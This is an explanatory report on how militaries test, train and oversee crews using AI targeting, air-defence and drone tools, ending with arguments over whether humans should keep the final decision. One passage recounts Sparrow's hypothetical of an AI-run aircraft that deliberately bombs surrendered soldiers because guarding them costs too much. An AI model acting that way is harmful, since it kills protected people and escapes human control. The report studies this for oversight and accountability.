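DASH fits several of these stages into two weeks. Programmers watch a crew work unaided, then write a tool for one kind of decision, which the crew tries in 45-minute simulations. DefenseScoop saw programmers sitting beside the battle managers and revising the software in response to their comments. Some programmers also ran the simulation themselves while airmen explained what to do. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, said the process "helped basically teach the vendors to speak the language".

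At the end, the organisers compare crews with and without the tools. The Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing also records workload and how people work with the software, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). The Air Force plans to turn the results into requirements, so that it can tell companies what it needs before they pitch their products. Henley reports that in the July 2026 trial, competing tools plugged into software that the government owns. This should make it easier to replace a tool that crews dislike.

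Watching people work has an advantage over interviewing them, because experts often can't explain their own decisions accurately. Michael Riley of HMS Gloucester believed he had seen the Iraqi missile accelerate, but it hadn't. A programmer who relied on his account would have built a tool to look for acceleration. But someone standing behind Riley would probably have missed the real cue, which Klein's team later found with the help of a recording. A tool modelled closely on a crew's work may also copy its habits, such as always sending a reconnaissance aircraft.

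Major General Robert Claude told The War Zone that the two-week schedule did not leave enough time "to build in the checks and balances". Companies also had to spend part of that time combining data from different sources. One team told DefenseScoop that the Air Force would get better tools if it released the data files when it invited bids.

### Scarlet Dragon, Air Combat Evolution and the drone wingmen

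The 18th Airborne Corps has kept operators and programmers together for much longer. Its Scarlet Dragon exercises started in 2020 around a table in the headquarters basement and now take place three times a year, according to the Department of War. Soldiers practise using Maven to find, choose and attack targets. They begin with simple simulations and work up to live fire at practice targets.

Probasco describes a 90-day cycle of development, testing, feedback and release, timed to the exercises. At least 21 companies took part, and managers sometimes gave two of them the same task to compare their approaches. Company engineers worked beside the soldiers, teaching them the system and noting what frustrated them. Some engineers also joined the soldiers on deployments abroad.

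This study is good evidence that soldiers shaped Maven, but weaker evidence that they made fewer mistakes with it. Its aim was to explain the project's success, it relies mainly on unattributed interviews with people involved, and it deliberately omits details of a system still in use. The general who championed the project judged progress by targeting efficiency. Army leaders hoped for 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If a cell of 20 people divided these decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Soldiers' feedback will tend to improve whatever their leaders measure, so the measures need to include an error rate from the start.

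Air Combat Evolution, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began in 2019, measured the pilots as well as the software. In early flights at the University of Iowa, a safety pilot in the front seat of a small jet moved the controls as an AI directed, but to the pilot in the back seat, the AI seemed to be flying. The pilot in the back had a separate battle-management task, while sensors recorded the pilot's physical responses and gaze. A pilot who kept looking out of the window to check the flying presumably trusted the AI less than one who concentrated on the task.

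Measuring behaviour in this way is more informative than asking pilots whether they trust the machine, because pilots in earlier experiments did not act as they said they would. But frequent glances are a problem only if the AI is flying well. To measure calibrated trust, researchers would have to make the AI fly badly on some runs and see whether pilots checked it more often.

In September 2023, the programme's AI flew a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard could take over, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. That is encouraging about the AI's flying, but it means the pilots got no practice in recognising a dangerous mistake. The War Zone mentions a pilot in earlier DARPA tests who switched off a cockpit AI before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. His decision showed either too little trust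 or good judgement, depending on what the AI would have done next.

The Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit gives prototypes to the people who may one day use them in war. It is working out how to use Collaborative Combat Aircraft, semi-autonomous drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force set up the unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada to start in simulation and move on to real flights (Slayton, 2025, *Air Force sets up new Experimental Operations Unit for Collaborative Combat Aircraft*). By April 2026, its members, rather than engineers or test pilots, were controlling Anduril's YFQ-44A prototype on every sortie of an exercise in California, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*.

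In July, the unit took the aircraft to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to practise Agile Combat Employment, the Air Force's plan for operating from scattered bases. Operators also test whether a few people can keep the drone flying away from its home base, and The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB* (2026) shows one of the unit's airmen refuelling it. MeriTalk's *Air Force tests collaborative combat aircraft in operational exercise* reports that the drones flew with crewed aircraft and took part in simulated scenarios.

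The unit may not have long to influence the design. The White House has requested nearly $1 billion for fiscal year 2027 to begin buying the drones, and the House has passed a bill that would cut their research and development funding by nearly $137 million. Once purchases begin, the software can still change, but changing the aircraft becomes expensive.

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, has said that "an 85% solution" now is infinitely better than a perfect one that never arrives. This is reasonable if the missing 15% is range or payload, which pilots can plan around, but not if the drone misidentifies aircraft in unfamiliar conditions and its operators do not know which conditions those are.

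### What a test of the team should measure

Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, argue that military testing has concentrated on equipment and neglected how it works with its operators. Testing the two together can change which product is judged better. In their hypothetical example, one tool is more accurate but gives only a verdict, while a second tool also shows its evidence, so crews catch more of its mistakes.

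| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong approvals, expert crew | Wrong approvals, ordinary crew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool A | 50 | 40 (catches 20%) | 40 (catches 20%) |
| Tool B | 80 | 20 (catches 75%) | 48 (catches 40%) |

Tool A does better when the software is tested alone, but experts approve half as many wrong recommendations with Tool B as with Tool A, so Tool B does better when experts take part in the test. The joint error rate is the number of wrong actions the crew and the tool take together, as a share of all cases. Testers should count both the wrong recommendations the crew approves and the sound ones it rejects, because otherwise a crew that rejected everything would score perfectly.

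Testers measure how long a crew takes to notice a machine fault by introducing one at a known time. The average can mislead because it may leave out crews that never notice. The share of crews that noticed before it was too late is a better measure. For example, a test that disabled the Gettysburg's IFF equipment without warning the crew would have shown how long they took to notice.

An override succeeds only if someone notices the fault, decides to act and acts in time. Suppose testers plant 50 faults. The crew notices 40, tries to stop the machine for 36 of them and stops it in time for 27. The override succeeds for only 54% of the faults, even though the stop button works every time. Testers also need to record overrides when the machine was right, because a crew that stops every shot will stop all the bad ones too.

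Workload is harder to measure. Pilots often rate it on the Bedford scale, where the lowest rating, 1, means insignificant workload. But Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) notes that nobody has yet developed a pilot rating scale for testing aircraft with AI. A low rating could mean the tool helps, or that the pilot has stopped checking it. Testers could help distinguish the two by giving the pilot a second task and watching how often they check the machine, as DARPA did.

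Finally, testers should switch the tool off partway through a test battle and compare the crew with one that never had it. This test is harder than the unaided run at the start of a DASH sprint because the crew has to take over a plan it did not build. Patriot crews faced a similar problem when they had to work out what was happening just as they needed to decide.

The Army has also been working on ways to measure trust. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Short, Cady and colleagues report collecting measures from more than 80 soldiers in tabletop exercises, mock battles, simulations and engineering trials.

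### US test guidance and the cuts of 2025

The main American rules for operational testing of AI, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), already cover much of this. Testers must evaluate whether users can predict what a system will do, including outside its expected limits, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Test plans must include a strategy for evaluating the human-machine team, and testers must keep a separate set of test data that the developers never see. For fielded systems, the manual calls for monitoring, early detection of changes in the incoming data, and the ability to return to an earlier version.

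The manual sets no pass marks for teamwork, and its entry on workload refers to how much work the system can handle, not the strain on its operator. It also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, until test methods mature. The exclusion covers Maven's language-model tools and the training method behind many dogfighting programs. A Department of Defense guidebook (2025) on developmental testing, the earlier engineering trials, discusses generative AI but says that testing it is "still in its infancy".

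In *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon's test policies did not fit its plans to field weapons faster. According to ExecutiveGov, GAO's recommendations included involving testers while officials are still shaping a programme's acquisition strategy.

By then, the Pentagon had cut the office that oversees operational testing. The services run the tests, and the office checks the plans and results for programmes on its oversight list. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed weapons delivery. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s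 Independent Test Office* (2025) reports a claimed saving of $300 million a year.

The appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the numbers by department, which add up as follows:

| | Authorised civilian posts |
| --- | --- |
| May 2025 | 89 |
| June 2025 | 30 |
| January 2026 | 45 |

The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. On these figures, the office had about three programmes per civilian post before the cuts, nearly six just after and about four in January 2026. These ratios are rough because the posts include administrative staff, and they do not measure lost expertise. Staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. A halt to a support contract also disrupted their access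 to test data for about two months.

GAO acknowledges that the changes streamlined some processes. Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* also thought the cuts could speed up fielding but risked losing independent oversight. That oversight is more valuable when operators, programmers and sponsors build a tool together, because most of the people who know the tool best then helped build it.

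### Attachment, expertise and rare failures

People may judge a tool generously if they helped to build it. In an experiment published in 2012, Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely found that people offered about 60% more for a plain storage box they had assembled than others offered for an identical one already built. No comparable experiment on military software seems to be public. Soldiers at Scarlet Dragon disabled algorithms when they noticed accuracy falling, which is some evidence the other way. The corps' deputy commander gave Maven only a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*. Working closely on a project may make people more attached to it but also teach them its faults. For this reason, one group of operators should help design the tool and another, with no stake in it, should carry out the operational test.

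The second group should also consist of ordinary operators. Armed forces tend to send capable, interested people to experimental units, and Mohan was his squadron's chief of standards. In the invented example, the experts' results would lead the military to buy Tool B, even though ordinary crews approve 48 wrong recommendations with it and 40 with Tool A. Experts are still the right people to ask what a tool is missing, but their scores do not predict how a tired crew with two years' experience will perform. The test should therefore include such crews and report their results separately.

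Rare failures are the hardest problem for fast development. If a tool makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 recommendations, a crew that reviews 200 of them has an 18% chance of seeing such a mistake. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. At the DASH 2 pace of roughly 20 problems an hour, one crew would need 150 hours to complete them. A new version 90 days later could make some of that evidence obsolete.

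More trials of the same kind may not help much. The 2025 guidebook warns that a small change in the input can sharply change a model's output, so failures may lie between the conditions that testers chose. It recommends testing average and worst-case performance separately, using software that searches for inputs that make the model fail. The software can run thousands of cases without a crew, and testers can then show operators the worst ones to see whether they notice the failures. But the results depend on how well the simulator represents real conditions. The DASH 3 simulation could not fully represent weather, so a search inside it could have missed the problem with infrared weapons and clouds.

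## How should operators be trained to work with AI?

Testing finds some of a tool's failures before a war, but the crew on duty has to recognise the rest. An analyst deciding whether a truck is carrying a missile launcher must be able to identify one without the tool's help, because otherwise they have nothing to compare its label with. They also need to know when the tool tends to fail, such as after rain or when netting covers a vehicle, and how to check a label in the time available. They must be able to reject a label or stop a strike, even when a senior officer wants the target. If the tool or the data link fails, they have to carry on more slowly without it.

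Training should aim for calibrated trust, because a crew that simply trusts its system more will also approve more of its mistakes. A course has worked if trainees reject more of the wrong recommendations without also rejecting more of the sound ones. Officials and suppliers often describe the aim simply as trust. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Michael Hiatt, whose company Epirus makes weapons for stopping drones, told a conference that airmen with only seconds to act must trust their system enough to "push that button".

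### Practice with planted errors

Letting trainees see the machine fail works better than telling them it might. In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. A computer aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested a repair. Students could check it by opening readings such as tank levels and gas flows. They first learned to find and repair faults by hand, and the researchers warned all of them that the aid could fail. During practice with the aid, only half of them saw it fail to raise an alarm, for two faults out of ten.

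In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice the tenth fault before the system reached a critical state, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail. By the next fault the aid missed, the first group had learned from experience and the gap had almost disappeared (22% against 18%).

For the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis. About three-quarters of the students carried out the wrong repair, whether or not they had practised with missed alarms. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, students who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid raised no alarm. Instructors therefore need to include both kinds of error in training. An analyst who has practised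 only with wrong labels may check every yellow box carefully and still overlook a launcher that has no box.

About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings they needed to reject it. Training therefore has to teach people to recognise what the evidence means, as well as to open it.

The groups had only about ten people each, and the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts because the test came on the same day as the practice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the wider research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found automation bias in experts as well as novices. They wrote that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The spacecraft experiment is consistent with this if "prevent" means eliminate, since about one in five of the better-prepared students still missed the fault. Planted errors seem to reduce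 the problem but not eliminate it, so a force that uses them still needs other safeguards.

Too many planted errors could teach crews to distrust a good tool. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that failures affected people's later behaviour more strongly than good experiences did. If a tool is wrong once in 100 recommendations, a realistic exercise with 50 recommendations will often contain no errors, so instructors have to raise the error rate. They should tell trainees the real rate afterwards and include some exercises without planted errors.

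Craig Martell, a former chief digital and AI officer at the Pentagon, argued in March 2026 that operators must train with AI systems to learn their limits. Axios' *Future of Defense* (2026) had announced an interview with him for 25 March. The student experiment supports him, because people learned something from experience that they had not learned from a warning. But Martell is now chief technology officer of Lockheed Martin, and a manufacturer could use his argument to leave the hard part of testing to its customers. Aerospace America quotes him criticising this too, saying that industry has "kind of punted the evaluation" of AI to the customer and should do more of it itself.

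Crews also cannot learn the limits of a function they do not know exists. Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface*, a guide to recent military research, summarises a paper by Lieutenant Colonel Shannon Beers on the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing fitted software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor, and left it out of the flight manuals. When the sensor gave false readings, pilots faced commands and warnings that nobody had trained them to understand, and two crashes killed 346 people.

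### Feedback on when trust was wrong

Trainees need to learn which way they err, and a single score can hide this. Suppose that a program makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. One trainee accepts all of them. Another accepts 62 of the right ones and rejects 18 of the 20 wrong ones. Both make 80 correct decisions, but they need opposite advice:

| | Wrong recommendations accepted | Right recommendations rejected | Correct decisions |
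| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trainee A | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Trainee B | 2 | 18 | 80 |

An instructor should also break the results down by conditions. Trainee A may be right to accept everything in clear weather if most of the 20 mistakes came after rain. Asking trainees to rate their confidence in each recommendation before they see the answer would show whether they have noticed the difference. A trainee who is 90% confident in labels that are right 60% of the time needs to learn to trust those labels less.

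Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada tested a related idea in 2020 with 116 online volunteers, who used a simulated drone to look for potholes. The volunteers could use the drone's automatic inspection, which became less reliable in some weather, or inspect the road themselves. When someone kept relying on the automatic inspection at the wrong times, a simple cue on the screen prompted them to reconsider, which significantly improved their choices. The volunteers were not soldiers and nothing was at stake, but the task resembles an analyst's choice between accepting a label and examining the picture.

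Because combat provides so little feedback, an exercise with known answers may be an analyst's only chance to discover that their trust was misplaced.

### Training with and without the tool

In a 2025 Air University thesis on battle management, Michael Brode argues that operators should train both with and without automation. According to Air University's summary, he wants them to understand what a system can really do, know when to override it and still function if it fails. Air University also summarises a paper in which Major Justin Gates uses the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447 as a warning. The aircraft lost its airspeed readings, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots were poorly prepared to take over so suddenly. Gates recommends more practice in manual flying in realistic scenarios.

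These arguments draw on cases and general principles, not trials of a training schedule. They rest partly on skill decay, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after a machine has been doing it. The best-known recent evidence for it comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI program to mark possible growths on the screen and used it on some days but not others. In colonoscopies done without the program, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% in the three months after. The 19 doctors had been in practice for an average of nearly 28 years. Marcin Romańczyk told Fortune (2025)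 that the result was a surprise and that over-reliance might be part of the cause.

The study also shows how a tool can look more useful than it is. Before the program was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of examinations with the program and 22.4% without it. Comparing only the two later rates makes the program look helpful, even though both are lower than the original rate. An army could make the same mistake if it waited until a targeting tool was in service to compare crews with and without it, so it should record how well crews work unaided before the tool arrives.

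The fall may have had other causes. The clinics carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first, largely because Poland had suspended a screening programme. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

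Two other studies found no decline:

| Study | Doctors | How they used the program | Detection without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland, 2025 | 19 | On some days | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Japan, 2025 | 53 | In half the examination rooms, over three years | Did not fall |
| Norway, 2026, experienced doctors | 6 | For one period, then removed | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
| Norway, 2026, less experienced doctors | 7 | For one period, then removed | 31.9% before, 36.3% after |

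The Norwegian figures come from *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). They count growths of at least 5 mm, so they are not directly comparable with the Polish ones. Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. The less experienced doctors found more growths while the program was on but did not clearly keep the gain once it was off, so they had not learned much from using it. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) found in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* that doctors in Japan who were already good at detecting adenomas kept improving on their unaided examinations.

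The Polish doctors also alternated between working with and without the program, so regular work without it may not explain the Japanese result. A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), raises a different concern, that the program may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Doctors in that study found more than twice as many invasive cancers in the examinations without the program. A targeting tool could similarly lead analysts to find more trucks but miss the important one.

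Together, these studies make skill decay a plausible risk, but they don't establish how fast it happens. They apply best to analysts who search images all day, which is a similar visual task. They apply less well to missile crews. A doctor examines patients every week and usually gets a laboratory result for tissue they remove, whereas a crew may never face a real attack, so its skills can fade from lack of practice even without AI. Armed forces also have more reason than doctors to prepare for losing the tool, because an enemy may try to jam their equipment or hide what they are looking for.

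No study here supports a particular schedule, such as one unaided day a week. A unit could start with one unaided exercise a month, compare scores with those from before the tool was introduced, and practise without it more often if scores have fallen.

### More expertise

Hawley concluded from his work on Patriot that automation calls for more expertise, although armed forces often hope it will let them use smaller, less experienced crews. The computer handles the routine cases and leaves the crew with the ones it cannot identify. If a system sorts 95 out of 100 contacts correctly, the crew must find the other five and identify them.

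According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, after the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory mainly recommended that the Army redesign its use of automation to give operators effective control, and that it re-examine how much expertise a crew needs. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, so telling them to be more careful would not have solved the problem.

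Hawley's later work for the Army distinguishes routine expertise, the ability to carry out a known procedure quickly and correctly, from adaptive expertise, which means understanding the system well enough to notice when the procedure doesn't fit. Drills build routine expertise, but they can weaken adaptive expertise if every drill ends with the crew firing at a real threat. To develop adaptive expertise, crews need to practice on varied cases, including friendly aircraft with broken transponders and false missile tracks, and have time to discuss them.

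*Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop program the Army built to introduce less experienced launch crews to complex problems. Software like this is cheap enough for crews to see many unusual cases between large exercises. However, it cannot replace years in the job, and an army that moves people to a new post as soon as they become good at this one will keep losing their expertise.

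### Training under stress

A crew that checks the computer carefully in a quiet classroom may stop doing so under attack. The US Navy began to study this after two disasters in the Persian Gulf. In 1987, the frigate USS Stark failed to defend itself against two Iraqi missiles, which killed 37 sailors. A year later, the Vincennes shot down an airliner. Johnston and Paris, of the Navy's training research centre in Orlando, write that these incidents led to the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme (TADMUS). The two ships made opposite mistakes, so simply training crews to fire sooner or later would have made one kind of mistake more likely.

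Stress-exposure training, one of the methods the programme developed, has three stages. Trainees first learn what stress does to attention and memory. They then practise skills for coping with it, such as deciding what to check first. Finally they do their real task while instructors gradually add noise, time pressure and conflicting reports. Starting with the hardest conditions would be less useful, because overwhelmed trainees learn little.

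Another method, critical thinking training, taught officers to treat their view of a contact as a story that might be wrong. The officer builds the story, looks for facts that don't fit, and asks what else could explain them. In one exercise, the instructor tells the officer to imagine that a perfect crystal ball has ruled the story out, and to explain how the evidence could still have arisen. On the Vincennes, this method would have required someone to explain why an attacking fighter was climbing. The exercise can also be applied to a machine's label. If a program labels an object a launcher, the operator assumes the label is wrong, then explains what else the object could be and why the program mislabeled it.

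Johnston and Paris report that experiments in the TADMUS programme showed improvements from stress-exposure training, critical thinking training and training for team leaders. Most military training has weaker evidence behind it. But TADMUS tested training and decision software separately for its first seven years, and only then began to study them together. Its displays also dated from the 1990s. The methods probably still help people think under pressure, but the programme could not test whether they help a crew question fluent text from a language model.

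### What armed forces teach now

Much of the new training is general. In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial language models, and offered staff free training. Such courses can teach people to write better requests and protect secret data, but they may not improve judgement in targeting. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to switch their answers to match its advice. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026) suggests more useful content. It warns that language models can present false information confidently and invent justifications for it, and says that users must understand how a tool's output may affect their biases, especially under stress. A practical lesson would give trainees a one-page intelligence summary with one false claim and have them trace every claim to its source.

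In December 2025, the US Army also created a career field for officers who specialise in AI and machine learning. These officers can help a unit choose, adapt and maintain its tools, and explain why a model fails in a particular place. They won't be available to every analyst at all hours, so analysts still need their own training.

The Marine Corps formed an Attack Drone Team in January 2025 and has since expanded its courses for drone operators. Learning to fly by hand is useful even if later drones steer themselves, because the pilot may be able to take over if the automatic guidance fails while the radio link still works. At the US Air Force Test Pilot School, students have helped to design and test AI agents for aircraft, according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026). This should teach them a lot about how such agents fail, though few ordinary pilots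 will get the same chance.

Ukrainian drone pilots learn in combat. They usually have video of their attacks, and the government gives units points towards new equipment for hits they can prove on video. Pilots therefore find out quickly whether they hit what they aimed at, but a pilot who correctly breaks off an attack earns no points. The British Army tried out Asgard, a network that uses AI to speed up targeting, during an exercise in Estonia in May 2025. The British government has promoted it mainly as a way to make the Army faster and more lethal.

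Officer education is changing more slowly. Hochfellner (2026) argues in *Operational Art In The Digital Age* that courses in campaign planning are not yet systematically designed to build competence with AI. He proposes simulated planning with compulsory periods of reflection. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want officers to write down the reasoning behind their decisions, have colleagues challenge it, and keep methods that work without AI. Writing the reasoning down before the outcome is known would be particularly useful, because people later misremember what they checked.

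AI may also improve the exercises. Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that the US Air Force asked companies in November 2025 for wargames in which AI agents play every participant and react on their own. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's studies and analysis, said it plans to use the same tools to explore plans for both sides. He also hopes that imitating individual commanders will help simulate the confusion of war. A crew could then face a different enemy each time instead of memorising a script. However, if both sides use the same tools, the simulated enemy may behave just as the crew's own software predicts. Human opponents, or agents built on different models, would be more likely to act in ways the software does not predict.

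### After a software update

Crews train on one version of a tool, and the next version may fail in different situations. During a test flight of the F-35 fighter in Nevada, an AI model helped identify sources of radio and radar signals. Lockheed Martin says engineers then retrained the model within minutes to identify a new type of signal and loaded the update for the next flight. CDO Magazine's *Lockheed Martin Tests AI-Enhanced Combat ID on F-35 Lightning II* (2026) reported the company's claim that this was the first time a tactical AI model had independently produced combat identifications in flight. Fast updates are valuable when an enemy changes its radar, but pilots cannot repeat a two-week course after each one.

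A more accurate version of an AI tool can even make the team perform worse. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed this in a 2019 experiment. People learned when to overrule a program, but after an update changed its errors, they kept trusting it in cases where it had become unreliable.

The supplier could therefore run both versions on the same cases and show operators where the results differ. Suppose the old version gets 20 out of 200 wrong and the new one gets 12 wrong, including five that the old one got right. The update has fixed 13 errors and added five. At two minutes each, an operator could review those 18 cases in 36 minutes. If the five new errors have something in common, such as snow, the unit should also practise with planted errors in snow. An update that lets the tool do something new, such as send a strike order, calls for a full course and another test of the crew.

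### A sample exercise

An invented training session based on the truck and the launcher shows how these methods fit together. The crew consists of an analyst, a targeting officer and a commander. The pictures come from a peacetime exercise, so the instructors know what every vehicle is. For each vehicle, the crew decides whether to recommend a strike. It can check a second camera view, any radio intercepts and the date of the picture.

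The instructors say only that the program can make mistakes. The exercise then has four stages, which take three hours and twenty minutes in all:

1. The crew identifies 20 vehicles without the program, in 40 minutes.
2. It goes through 60 vehicles in an hour with the program working normally.
3. It goes through another 60 in an hour, with planted faults.
4. The program shuts down, and the crew identifies 20 more vehicles without it, in 40 minutes.

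In the third stage, rain has covered many of the vehicles in mud. Of the 60 vehicles, 12 are launchers. The program labels nine of the launchers correctly and puts no box around the other three. It also labels six lorries and farm machines as launchers. All nine of its mistakes involve muddy vehicles, a pattern the crew can discover. In one case, a bus stops beside the target after the crew has approved a simulated strike, and the crew has 40 seconds to call off the strike.

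The results might look like this:

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong labels approved | 4 of 6 |
| Launchers found without a box | 1 of 3 |
| Correct labels rejected | 1 of 9 |
| Relevant evidence opened before approval | 50% |
| Time from the first planted fault to reporting a pattern | 22 minutes |
| Time to call off the strike | 25 seconds |
| Correct without the program, first and last stages | 16 of 20, then 13 of 20 |

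The crew made seven mistakes on the 60 vehicles in the third stage, a score of 88%, compared with nine mistakes for the program alone. Four of the crew's mistakes were recommendations to strike harmless vehicles. The fall from 16 to 13 in the unaided stages could easily be chance, so the instructors should combine it with results from other crews before worrying about it.

Before revealing the answers, the instructors ask each person how many of the program's 15 labels were wrong. The analyst says two, but the answer is six. The instructors then review the four wrong approvals with the crew, using the computer's log instead of the crew's memory. In three cases, nobody had opened the second camera view. In the fourth, the analyst opened it and still thought the vehicle was a launcher. The crew needs a firmer habit of checking to prevent the first kind of error and more practice at recognising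 launchers to prevent the second.

The crew next looks for what the mistakes had in common and writes itself a rule. It first proposes ignoring the program after rain. The instructors point out that four of the nine correct labels were also on muddy vehicles, so this rule would throw away good information. The crew settles on opening a second view of every labeled muddy vehicle and searching the unlabeled ones as time allows.

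A week later, the crew repeats the exercise with new vehicles and a different fault, in which the tracker mixes up two trucks under a bridge. This tests whether the crew has learned to check the program in general or only when mud is involved. Later runs add radio noise, tighter time limits and a senior officer asking for more targets. One of these runs has no planted faults, so the instructors can see whether the crew has started rejecting correct labels.

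## Should a human always keep the last word?

The trained crew in the sample exercise made seven mistakes on 60 vehicles, while the program alone made nine. A better program could make fewer mistakes than the crew, and accuracy would then be a reason to let the program decide. An argument for always giving a person the last word therefore has to hold even when the program is more accurate.

### Someone has to answer for the dead

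Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, run by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The AI may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow finds a problem with charging anyone here:

- The programmers may have warned buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, and they cannot predict what a system that learns from experience will choose.
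- The commander sent the aircraft out but did not choose this target and could not control the choice.
- Punishing the machine would mean nothing unless it could suffer.

Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when no one can fairly be blamed for the deaths an autonomous weapon causes. Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who choose whom to shoot but are too young to be blamed, while the adults who sent them do not control each shot. He argues that a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the people it kills. Using the weapon would therefore wrong either its victims, because no one answers for their deaths, or an officer who is punished for something beyond their control.

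*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) replies that the responsibility gap depends on the incoherent idea of a machine that really makes decisions but is not responsible for them. If the machine is only a complicated tool, its users are responsible, as they are for artillery shells that land off target. Sparrow's example of child soldiers partly answers this objection, since children make decisions without being fully responsible for them. The law may also be able to narrow the gap, since, as IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out, it has long dealt with people who direct others to do harm. A senior officer could also agree beforehand to answer for whatever the weapon does, which is fairer than blaming someone who never agreed. Simpson and Müller's *Just War and Robots’ Killings* (2016) argues that responsibility is the wrong test, and that the most important question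 is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly.

These replies work fairly well for current weapons, which are much closer to artillery than to Sparrow's aircraft. But giving a human the last word does not remove the problem. Sparrow notes that it also arises when a pilot makes the final decision but relies on a computer to identify hostile aircraft.

### Judging the particular case

Another argument is that nobody should kill a person without considering that person. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), worried about the loss of human agency in decisions to use force and the loss of dignity. Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit who has done humanitarian work in Nigeria, takes the strictest view in *The machines must not choose who dies*. He argues that greater accuracy would not make killing people autonomously acceptable, because whoever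 launched the weapon never has to face the particular death. He wants the autonomous killing of people to be as unlawful as using poison.

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, draws on Thomas Nagel to give this a philosophical basis. He argues that even in war people must treat an enemy as a person, which includes recognising what makes that person a legitimate target, and that when a machine selects the target, no one has done so. He acknowledges that the argument is strongest if the machine is considered the killer, and that if it is only the means by which a commander kills, whether its use is disrespectful depends largely on convention.

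Many ordinary attacks fail the same test. Neither a gunner shelling a hillside nor an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name considers the people he may kill as individuals. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) adds that violations of dignity would often be invisible in practice. A dead soldier's family might never learn whether a person or a program chose him. That makes a ban harder to enforce but doesn't justify the killing.

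The argument for keeping a human in charge is stronger when a decision involves more than identifying a target. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes how, in British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike may split a coalition or anger a country whose support a peace settlement needs. No fixed rule settles whether forces should strike, so it would be very hard to show in a test that a machine makes that judgement better than a person.

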